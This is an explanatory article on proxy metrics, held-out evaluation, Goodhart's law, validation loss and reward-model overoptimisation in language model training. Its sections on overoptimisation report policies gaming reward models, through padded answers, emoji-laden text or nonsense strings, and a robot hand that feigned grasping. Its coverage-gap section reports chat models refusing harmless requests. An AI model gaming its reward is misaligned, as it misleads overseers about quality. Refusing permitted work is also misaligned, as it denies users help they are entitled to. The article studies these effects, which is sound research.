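# Proxy metrics and held-out evaluation in choosing what an AI model is optimised for

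## What proxy metrics and held-out evaluation are

A proxy metric is a quantity that a team measures or optimises because the quantity of real interest is too costly, slow or vague to use directly. For example, language model developers want a model that helps its users, writes working code and gets its facts right, but they can't measure these qualities directly as often as they need to. Instead, they measure how well the model predicts text, what grade an automatic judge gives its answers, and how many questions it gets right on a public test. Held-out evaluation is the practice of keeping some tests out of both training and decision-making, so that the team can check afterwards whether the other metrics measured what it hoped.

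All this matters most when a team has several candidates, can develop only one of them further, and finds that different metrics favour different ones. The candidates might be two data mixes, or five checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, follows a model with 8 billion parameters through three successive stages of training. The average over twelve tests rises from 60.6 to 64.7 to 65.1. Over the same stages, the safety score falls from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5, the score on a coding test called HumanEval slips from 86.2 to 83.9, and the win rate in a chat comparison almost triples. The last version has the best average, but giving every test equal weight is itself a decision, and a customer who cares mostly about safety would not make it.

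A team also can't afford to train a full model for every option. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of fully open models, that one complete run of their 32-billion-parameter model takes about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs and costs $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. They therefore made many decisions using much smaller models. Small models often do no better than chance on mathematics and code, so the team measured how much probability a small model assigned to the correct answer. This probability is a proxy for a large model's test score, which is itself a proxy for usefulness.

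Teams watch different metrics at different stages of training. In pretraining, which comes first and uses most of the computing power, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Teams usually track loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the text that actually comes next. They also compute loss on text outside the training data, which is called validation loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict text, but from examples of requests with good answers. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, recommends validation loss as a sign of progress at this stage too.

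In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks a sum, or a reward model, a second model that predicts how human raters or another judge would score a response. Loss can fluctuate while the model improves, so Hugging Face suggests watching the mean reward instead, together with KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the copy it started from. Actual recipes follow the same pattern with more stages. Olmo 3, for example, adds a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion selected tokens, and preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers.

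### Three uses of a metric

A team can use a metric as a training objective, as a criterion for choosing between candidates, or as a final check. A metric that is reliable in one of these uses may be misleading in another, because the optimisation pressure on it differs.

When a metric is the training objective, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters in whatever direction improves the score. If some odd behaviour scores highly, training has a fair chance of finding it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reinforcement learning as an optimiser strong enough to extract all the available reward from its environment. According to Hugging Face, without a limit on how far the model may drift, it can produce text full of exclamation marks and emojis or, in the worst cases, strings that bear no relation to natural language but still earn high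 rewards.

Choosing between candidates puts less pressure on a metric than training the model on it, because the team only takes the highest scorer from a short list. But the highest score tends to reflect luck as well as quality. Suppose ten recipes are equally good, and their test scores vary randomly on a normal curve with a standard deviation of one point. The winner will score, on average, about 1.5 points above its true level. With a hundred recipes, the figure is about 2.5 points. The pressure on the metric therefore keeps growing, though slowly, as the team compares more candidates.

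A final check puts no optimisation pressure on the metric, provided that nothing in the model depends on the result. A team can easily break this condition by changing the recipe after a poor result and running the check again. It is then using the metric to select a model, whatever it calls the test. The distinction between evaluating a model and selecting one is much older than language models. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, treats them as separate tasks with separate techniques.

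### Training, development and held-out data

The three uses call for three bodies of data. Training data are what the algorithm adjusts the parameters on. A development set consists of tests that the team keeps out of training but consults repeatedly while it makes choices. A held-out set serves neither purpose, and the team consults it only once the choices are fixed. (Many textbooks use "validation set" for the development set and "test set" for the held-out one. Others swap the two words, which helps nobody.)

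A test can stop being held out even if its questions never leak into the training data. Suppose a team agrees on a primary evaluation suite, the set of tests that will decide between candidates when other metrics disagree. The team runs the suite every week and keeps whichever changes raise the score. No model trains on the questions. After a year, though, the data mix, the learning rate and a hundred smaller settings are the ones that happened to do well on those questions. Information about the questions has reached the model through the team's choices, which makes the suite a development set rather than a held-out test.

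The team behind *Tulu 3* planned for this. It split its tests into a development half and an "unseen" half and did not look at the unseen scores while it worked, so that it could see afterwards how far its own decisions about data mixtures, algorithms and settings had overfitted the tests it was watching. Ettinger and colleagues did something similar with four benchmarks, and ran none of them on Olmo 3 before its release. One of the four is BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. In the Tülu project that same benchmark sat in the development half, although both projects come from the Allen Institute for AI. No test is held-out by nature, then. It is held out from a particular set of decisions. (A purist would add that people who tuned one model against a test carry some of that experience into the next project.)

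Held-out results can be hard to interpret. On the development tests for mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model averages 54.7 and IBM's slightly larger Granite 3.3 averages 41.5. On DeepMind Math, one of the four held-out benchmarks, Granite scores higher, with 32.2 to Olmo 3's 23.7. The Olmo team may have fitted its recipe to the mathematics tests it could see, or DeepMind Math may cover a different sort of mathematics that Granite's training happened to suit. These scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. But the previous model, OLMo 2, scored 16.2 on DeepMind Math, so some of Olmo 3's progress did extend beyond the development tests.

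### What ground truth can mean

A team checks a proxy against ground truth, which is the outcome the team wants or the most trusted available measurement of that outcome. Ground truth makes sense only relative to a stated purpose.

In some experiments, researchers choose a model whose scores they treat as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which studied what happens when training pushes a reward score too far. They needed many trusted scores, and human raters are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models (from 3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels. They could then optimise against a small model and measure the gold reward at every point. Because the gold score is correct by definition,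 the gap between it and the proxy score is easy to measure, but the experiment gives no evidence about whether the gold model reflects what people prefer.

For most assistants the trusted measurement is human judgement, which itself differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues note that raters sometimes choose an option that only appears to match their intent, and give the example of a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. In other cases the trusted measurement is a hidden test, such as a benchmark that a team leaves unopened until release. Hidden tests are a decent standard for the skills they cover.

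Results in use come closest to measuring what a model is meant to achieve. Lambert lists some of the signs users leave, such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. This evidence is available only after people have the model, and it can be ambiguous, since a user may also close the tab because they got what they came for. Human ratings measure the goal less directly, so although they can be the ground truth in a study of reward models, they may be only a proxy in a study of whether a product helps people.

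### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Goodhart's law is the general reason to distrust a proxy once a model is optimised for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

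*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes someone who has a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and who accepts only those states of the world where the proxy exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. MIRI's summary *New paper* (2018) gives the example of height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is six foot three. In the extremal kind, selection reaches values so unusual that the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest man on record, for example, was eight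 foot eleven and needed leg braces to walk.

The causal kind arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure without improving what students learn. The adversarial kind requires another party with different aims. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

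Whether optimising a proxy merely disappoints or does actual damage depends on which of these is at work. With independent, normally distributed noise that averages zero, the expected value of the goal G for a candidate with proxy score M is

mean of G + (M − mean of G) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If noise varies as much as true quality does, half of an apparent gain is real. Half a gain is still a gain, and on this model true quality never falls as the proxy rises. Yet in the experiments of Gao and colleagues the gold reward rose and then fell. They expect the extremal kind to be mainly responsible, and answer length illustrates how. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it scores length highly, and reinforcement learning then produces answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. Length can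 also mislead in the causal way: if informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer adds words without adding information. They did not expect to see the adversarial kind, because the models they studied were too weak for it, and they warned against extending their curves to models that are not.

In later theory, much of the danger depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy between proxy and goal follows a normal curve. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so past some point a higher score is a bad sign. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) adds that it can matter a great deal whether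 the size of the error depends on the goal itself. For a team choosing models, a proxy's good record on ordinary candidates is therefore weak evidence about the highest-scoring ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal effects harder to anticipate because they set in sharply.

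### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Overfitting and overoptimisation are often used interchangeably, but they are different problems. A model overfits when it does well on the examples it trained on and worse on new examples of the same task, because the training sample was too narrow even though the measure is sound. Overoptimisation occurs when raising a proxy further lowers what it stands for. Lambert explains that the model then does get better at earning reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward was never quite the right measure. His examples are long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens that a model repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

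Testing a model on new questions of the same type will reveal overfitting, but it may not reveal overoptimisation, because a reward model that overrates long answers will overrate them on new prompts too. Detecting overoptimisation requires a different measurement, closer to the ground truth. The distinction between the two terms is partly a matter of preference. Gao and colleagues suggest treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

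### Evaluation gaps and coverage gaps

An evaluation gap is a measured shortfall in a model's score relative to a target, an earlier version or a rival. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the largest reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family scores 57.5 and the comparable Qwen 3 model scores 67.3, a gap of 9.8 points. Some authors instead use the phrase for the difference between a model's test results and its performance in the real world. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists poor transfer to the real world among the problems with benchmarks.

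A coverage gap is something that matters in use but that no test in the suite measures. The unseen tests in *Tulu 3* cover every skill on the team's list except safety, so there is no independent check on the falling safety score from the development tests. A model can also score well because of a coverage gap. Lambert recounts that in 2023 several prominent chat models refused harmless requests because of single words, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Those models would have received full marks for refusing on a suite that contained only dangerous requests. Developers later built tests to measure excessive refusal.

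## Training and validation loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Cross-entropy loss takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that did come next, and averages its negative logarithm over all T tokens in the text:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, one it gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 nats, and one it gave a probability of 1% adds 4.6. A loss of 2.0 nats per token means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 14%, taken as a geometric mean across the text.

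In a single pass over the data, training loss (the same average on the training data) stays close to validation loss, because the training run records the loss on each passage before the model learns from it. The two diverge when the data repeats. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters for 100 passes over the same 75 million tokens of web text. Validation loss was lowest on the 16th pass and then rose for the rest of the run, as the model memorised its training text.

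Training loss can also favour the wrong settings. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) compared batch sizes (the number of text sequences a model processes before each update) for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After many passes over the data, batches of 16 sequences gave a lower training loss than batches of 64, but a higher validation loss. Validation loss is therefore the better measure for choosing between candidates.

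### Why teams rely on loss

Measuring validation loss takes little labour or compute. It needs no questions, answer keys or judges, and the model doesn't have to write anything, since one pass through a text scores every token in it. Min measured it on 100 million tokens, which leaves very little sampling error. By comparison, COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, has 100 questions, so chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by 5 points in either direction.

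Loss also changes smoothly with a model's parameters, whereas a right-or-wrong score changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. This difference matters most for small models, whose scores on hard tests are often close to chance.

For planning, the main attraction is that loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow. The standard formula is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no increase in either will remove, and researchers fit the remaining constants to past runs. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted an extended version to about 340 small runs and estimated α at 0.28 and β at 0.44. On those figures, doubling the model's size shrinks the second term by 18%, and doubling the data shrinks the third by 26%.

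They also fitted the formula to only the models with 14 and 30 million parameters, and used it to predict the losses of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, good enough for planning a budget. But at a loss of 3 nats, 8% is 0.24 nats, and most of the recipes a team has to choose between differ in loss by less than that.

### What the average hides

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular task. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and that a new model cuts its loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 1. The model is much better at arithmetic, but its overall loss has fallen by only 0.002. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the random seed could move the estimate of a recipe's best achievable loss by up to 0.02, ten times as much.

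Loss has fewer coverage gaps than a test suite, but it weights everything by how often it occurs in the validation text, so commas and stock phrases count for far more than proofs. It can also miss a skill altogether. Chen and colleagues tried fill-in-the-middle, a training method useful for completing code, which rearranges a passage so that the model learns to supply a missing stretch from the text on both sides. They left it out of their later experiments because it lowered the lowest validation loss only from 4.015 to 3.947, while the best single method reached 3.841. But they measured loss on ordinary left-to-right prediction, which doesn't test whether the model had learned to fill gaps.

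### Bits per byte

Losses per token are comparable only between models that cut text into the same tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually packs more text into each token, which leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions. Researchers get round this by dividing by bytes, because a text has the same number of bytes whichever model reads it:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

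Here ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes, while model B has a loss of 2.2 and its tokens average 4.6 bytes. Model A scores 0.72 bits per byte and model B scores 0.69, so model B predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Over a million bytes, A makes 250,000 predictions with a total loss of 500,000 nats, and B makes about 217,000 with a total loss of about 478,000.

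Researchers can also compute bits per byte on only the correct answer to a test question, which excludes most of the irrelevant tokens. The Olmo 3 team measured its small models this way.

### Studies in which loss tracks capability

Qin and colleagues provide the most favourable recent evidence for loss as a proxy metric. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on between 30 million and 30 billion tokens of fresh text. Some models also saw the same text repeatedly, and others saw paraphrases of it written by another model. They plotted each model's benchmark results against its validation loss in bits per byte.

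Qin and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on five tests of reading and common sense, and by bits per byte on the correct answer for harder tests, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When capability was compared with validation loss, all the runs fell on a single curve, both on average and for each benchmark separately. Two models with the same loss were about equally capable, whether they had reached it through size, fresh text, repetition or paraphrase. Qin and colleagues therefore call validation loss a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that once the loss is known, the training method adds no further information.

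The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The largest model has over 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, and a trend across such a range can look very clear even when neighbouring points are in the wrong order. A team usually has to choose between neighbouring points, such as two recipes for a model of one size whose losses differ by a few hundredths. Part of the evidence also compares one loss with another, since bits per byte on an answer is a loss too. And because Qin and colleagues tuned learning rate and weight decay for the lowest validation loss, we can learn little from the curve about models trained with settings that gave a higher loss.

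Kim and colleagues tested loss in a way closer to how a team would use it. They asked how to train the best model on only 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. Their methods included much stronger weight decay than usual (a setting that shrinks the parameters a little at every update) and ensembles, in which several separately trained models average their predictions. They chose all their recipes by validation loss and ran no benchmarks until the end of the project. The three benchmarks they used were therefore a proper held-out set, and models with lower loss made fewer errors on them on average. The best ensemble outperformed the best model without the extra weight decay by 9%.

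However, the gaps in loss were wide. The standard recipe reached 3.75 nats, a well-tuned model with 300 million parameters reached 3.57, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 3.32. The result is good evidence that large improvements in loss are worth having, but weaker evidence about small ones.

Kim and colleagues also found that the settings that gave a single model its lowest loss were not the best for members of an ensemble. The ensemble did better when its members were trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay, which overfitted each member more but improved the average of their predictions. Choosing settings for the ensemble lowered the estimated limit of its loss from 3.34 to 3.27.

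Min, who also selected by validation loss, changed how a model trains on repeated data, for example by packing the documents into new sequences on every pass. The new recipe improved validation loss at all three model sizes. It also improved bits per byte on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage. This agrees with Kim's result, but it is weaker evidence than a separate measure of accuracy would be, because validation loss and bits per byte are both losses.

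### Studies in which the lowest loss is not the best choice

Evidence against relying on loss goes back at least to 2022. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu and colleagues used simplified datasets on which a model could reach the lowest statistically possible loss. They found that training for longer after the loss had stopped falling, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm could each produce models with the same loss but different results on later tasks. Among models with the same loss, the better ones tended to be "flatter", meaning that small changes to their parameters raised the loss less.

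Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar mismatch in more realistic pretraining. They pretrained five groups of models, changing only the weight decay within each group, and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The table gives the best weight decay in each group, first by validation loss and then by average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1.

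| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Lowest validation loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two columns agree only for the 4-billion-parameter model, for which Han and colleagues compared just three values (0, 0.1 and 1.0). With a finer search, the columns might have differed there too.

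The OLMo-2 models with 140 tokens per parameter show the conflict between validation loss and performance after fine-tuning most clearly. Their losses were 2.6088 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0, yet both of the models with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The 0.012 gap between the first two losses could be noise, but the 0.098 gap between the first and third is less likely to be. Loss was a poor guide to how well these models would learn something new, although it had ranked them correctly before fine-tuning, when their average accuracy on five standard benchmarks was 61%, 60% and 56% respectively.

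Han and colleagues suggest some reasons, which they describe as correlational. With higher weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily read a text's topic or sentiment from the model's internal state, and the model overfitted its training data less. They didn't test models above 4 billion parameters or any later training other than supervised fine-tuning, and they accept that a much lower loss may outweigh adaptability in very large models with very long training runs.

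Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, made a comparison across many more tasks, in chemistry. They pretrained models to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings of symbols. They then used the models to predict molecular properties in 36 tasks, either by fine-tuning the whole model or by training only a linear layer on top of it.

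Loss fell with more parameters, data or training time, but the effect on the 36 tasks depended on which of these was increased. Across seven models of different sizes, those with lower loss mostly got better results. Extra data helped up to 2.7 billion tokens, after which results levelled off or got worse. Across 17 checkpoints from a single run, fine-tuned performance soon stopped improving, and with the linear layer, lower loss went with worse performance on 26 of the 36 tasks. Unfamiliar test molecules can't explain this, because the model's loss on them kept falling too.

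Sagawa and Kojima also tried a measure of flatness like the one Liu and colleagues had used. Like loss, it improved steadily during training, and it was no better than loss at identifying the checkpoints that did well. Their models had at most 204 million parameters and learned to fill in hidden symbols, so the figures may not carry over to chat models. Still, loss did worst at picking checkpoints, which every language model team has to do.

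In the study by Chen and colleagues, a model's loss only roughly predicted its benchmark rank, even without later training. They compared one ordinary model with seven that had trained on altered versions of the same text, for instance with some tokens replaced at random or with the text reversed. All seven had a lower loss and a higher average score on five benchmarks than the ordinary model, but the model with the highest average, 43.3%, had only the fourth-lowest loss.

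The eight models make 28 pairs. In 19 of these, the model with the lower loss also has the higher average score, and two pairs are tied. Loss therefore has a decision accuracy (the share of pairs that a proxy ranks in the same order as the trusted measurement) of 68%. Without the ordinary model, the figure drops to 57% (12 of 21 pairs), not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Much of that disagreement could come from noise in the benchmarks. The eight averages span only 2.3 points, and sampling error on COPA's 100 questions can by itself shift a five-test average by about a point. Without COPA, one of the seven altered models falls below the ordinary one. Because the benchmarks are noisy, Chen and colleagues treat loss as their main metric and use the benchmarks only as supporting evidence. Disagreement with a benchmark is weak evidence against a proxy when the benchmark is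 noisier than the proxy.

### Whether the studies differ in what they hold fixed

Differences in corpus, tokenizer or model family don't explain the conflict, because loss can be an unreliable guide even when all three stay the same. Han's Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models have different vocabularies, of 32,000 and about 100,000 tokens, but the mismatch appears within each family, between models that share a tokenizer, a corpus and a size. Sagawa and Kojima found a mismatch between checkpoints of a single run. A fair comparison of losses per token still requires the same corpus, tokenizer and model family.

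Whether the models were trained further after pretraining explains more of the pattern. Qin, Kim and Min mainly tested models as they came out of pretraining, and loss predicted their performance well. Han's team and the two chemists trained their models further, and loss was a worse predictor. The three OLMo-2 models are the best evidence for this explanation, since loss ranked them correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards.

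How well loss predicts fine-tuned results also seems to depend on how the candidate models differ. Among the chemical models, loss still tracked fine-tuned results when the models differed in size. A larger model may well both predict and adapt better, whereas changing weight decay or training time can improve one and worsen the other. Qin's single curve and Han's mismatch are therefore compatible. Fine-tuning Qin's models, including versions with unusual weight decay, would show whether they still fall on one curve, but none of these studies did this.

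The stage of training at which a team measures loss also matters. Most training runs end by lowering the learning rate, which usually brings the loss down. Chen and colleagues saved money by comparing models before this final phase, using the early loss as a proxy for the final loss. The ranking mostly stayed the same, but one model that had been well behind another, at 3.995 against 3.910, finished level with it after its loss fell to 3.909.

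Two gaps in the evidence matter for anyone building a real model. First, none of these studies tested whether the conflict grows or fades beyond 140 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which Han found it most clearly. Production models often exceed that ratio, as Olmo 3 did at both of its sizes. Second, teams often use loss to choose between data mixes, but the models within each of these comparisons learned from the same corpus. A mix with more code could raise the loss on web pages and still produce the better programming model. A mix that happens to resemble the validation text will get a lower loss, whether or not it is more useful.

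### Loss after supervised fine-tuning

InstructGPT, the 2022 model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is a well-known counterexample to Hugging Face's advice to watch validation loss during supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned it on example answers for 16 passes. Validation loss began to get worse after the first pass, but human preference ratings and reward-model scores kept improving, so they chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score.

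Validation loss can rise while a model's answers stay good. Suppose a request has two equally good answers, and the people who wrote the validation data used each half the time. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats per answer. If more training moves the probabilities to 99% and 1%, the loss rises to 2.31 nats, though every answer the model writes is still good. The loss penalises the model for putting too much probability on one answer, which a person who reads a single answer doesn't notice.

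Too much certainty in a model can do harm if reinforcement learning comes next, because that stage can reinforce only answers the model sometimes produces. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, a paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, examined whether a high benchmark score after supervised fine-tuning predicts a good result after reinforcement learning. The experiments used seven mathematics benchmarks and hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and found that high scores were often misleading. In some cases, reinforcement learning on a model whose score had improved gave a worse result than reinforcement learning on the original model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only on short examples, for instance, could raise the score but often led to a worse model after reinforcement learning.

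Two other metrics predicted the final results better than the benchmark score after fine-tuning did. One was loss on reasoning examples that the model had not trained on. The other was pass@k at large k, which is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. For example, a model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% with one attempt and still 50% with 64. A model with a 30% chance on every question scores 30% with one attempt but almost 100% with 64, so reinforcement learning has correct answers to work with on every question. In the experiments, using these two metrics in place of the score after fine-tuning raised the rank correlation with final results by up to 0.5. Loss takes much less compute than pass@k, because the model only has to read one existing answer per question, whereas pass@256 requires it to write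 at least 256.

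## Reward scores and reward-model accuracy

OpenAI's researchers chose the final fine-tuned InstructGPT model by its reward-model score, which estimates how much people would like what a model writes, instead of by how well it predicts text. Teams that take this approach use two proxy metrics. They watch the reward score to see how training is going, and they use reward-model accuracy to decide which reward model to train against. Reward-model accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as human raters or another trusted judge. Either metric can be high while the language model is getting worse.

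### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these comparisons, the team takes a language model, adds an output that produces a single number r for any answer, and trains it so that differences in r predict the raters' choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

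probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being the one the rater prefers. A one-point lead raises a response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. A pair's loss is 0.13 nats if the rater's choice leads by two points and 2.13 nats if it trails by two.

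Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result. A reward of 3.2 therefore means little by itself, and average rewards from two reward models can't be compared until they are on a common scale. Gao and colleagues did this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting model's average was zero.

### Two ways to optimise against the score

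Researchers use the term "policy" for the language model they are optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. This process does not change the policy's parameters.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, updating it after each round of scored answers so that the next round comes from the new version. The usual objective is

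average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

where λ sets how heavily drift counts against the policy. Best-of-n can only select from what the starting model would write anyway, if only rarely. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, so it can reach answers that the starting model would almost never produce.

KL divergence provides a shared, though imperfect, scale for comparing the two methods. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

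### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how far a team can push a reward score before quality falls. They used a gold model to label pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. They trained proxy reward models on 90% of the labelled pairs and tested them on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

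The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fitted the results well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The constants α and β come from fitting each curve to the data, with α describing the early gains and β describing how quickly they run out. (The second curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start, as the paper acknowledges.)

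For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. At d = 3.16, or about 60,000 samples per prompt, it has fallen to 1.16. Sampling over 40 times as much would therefore produce slightly worse answers, even though the proxy score would keep rising.

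For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7. If a more robust reward model brings β down to 0.4, the peak moves out to d = 4.5 and rises to 1.79. A modest improvement in β therefore buys a lot of room. (The constants don't carry over between methods. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning curve would not peak until d was about 55.)

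Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n curve on new data. They chose its form after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran up to 60,000 and found that the prediction held. The reinforcement learning curve also extrapolated to larger KL values, but they had already seen that data when they chose its form.

Results for individual prompts are much messier than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the winner was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, an answer about potholes won. Its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, so the gold model evidently misjudged this riddle too.

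Larger reward models did better. As they grew, β fell smoothly, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. More comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 of them a reward model of any size was barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as many fresh comparisons raised it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extended the range, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, and tracked the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach. The gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data bought a similar improvement. (The paper's theory predicts the square root of the logarithm, but that fits only a hair better, with an R² of 0.992 against 0.990.)

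The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, didn't overoptimise more than the smaller one. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covers only these two sizes.

Many teams rely on the KL penalty, the λ term above, to keep a policy from exploiting the reward model. In these experiments, a penalty raised the proxy reward at any given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. Penalised runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence and settled at an earlier point on it, so stopping an unpenalised run sooner would have given the same gold reward. Gao's measurements don't support Lambert's claim that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance, but they come from one set-up, and the paper warns that the result could be particularly sensitive to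 training settings.

A real team has no gold model for locating the peak, but one substitute is to hold out a reward model. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This check takes little extra effort and is worth doing, but it can only catch errors that the two models don't share. If the raters liked padded answers, both halves of the data would reflect that preference.

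### Why noise alone can't cause the fall

If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, the formula for regressional effects would apply. If the noise had the same variance as the true reward, a proxy gain of 2 would mean an expected true gain of 1. If the noise had three times the variance of the true reward, the expected true gain would be 0.5. More noise would make the expected gain smaller but never negative.

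The result is exact when reward and noise are both normally distributed, and nearly exact when the noise stays within a narrow range. Since the gold reward in Gao et al. did fall, their experiments must not have met those conditions.

Rare, large errors in the reward score can undo the gains from sampling more answers. If one answer in 10,000 contains a quirk that adds ten points to the score of an otherwise average answer, best-of-10 sampling includes such an answer on 0.1% of prompts, best-of-1,000 on about 10%, and best-of-60,000 on almost all of them. The quirky answer is always selected when it appears, so heavy sampling brings the policy back to average quality, and below it if the quirk does any harm.

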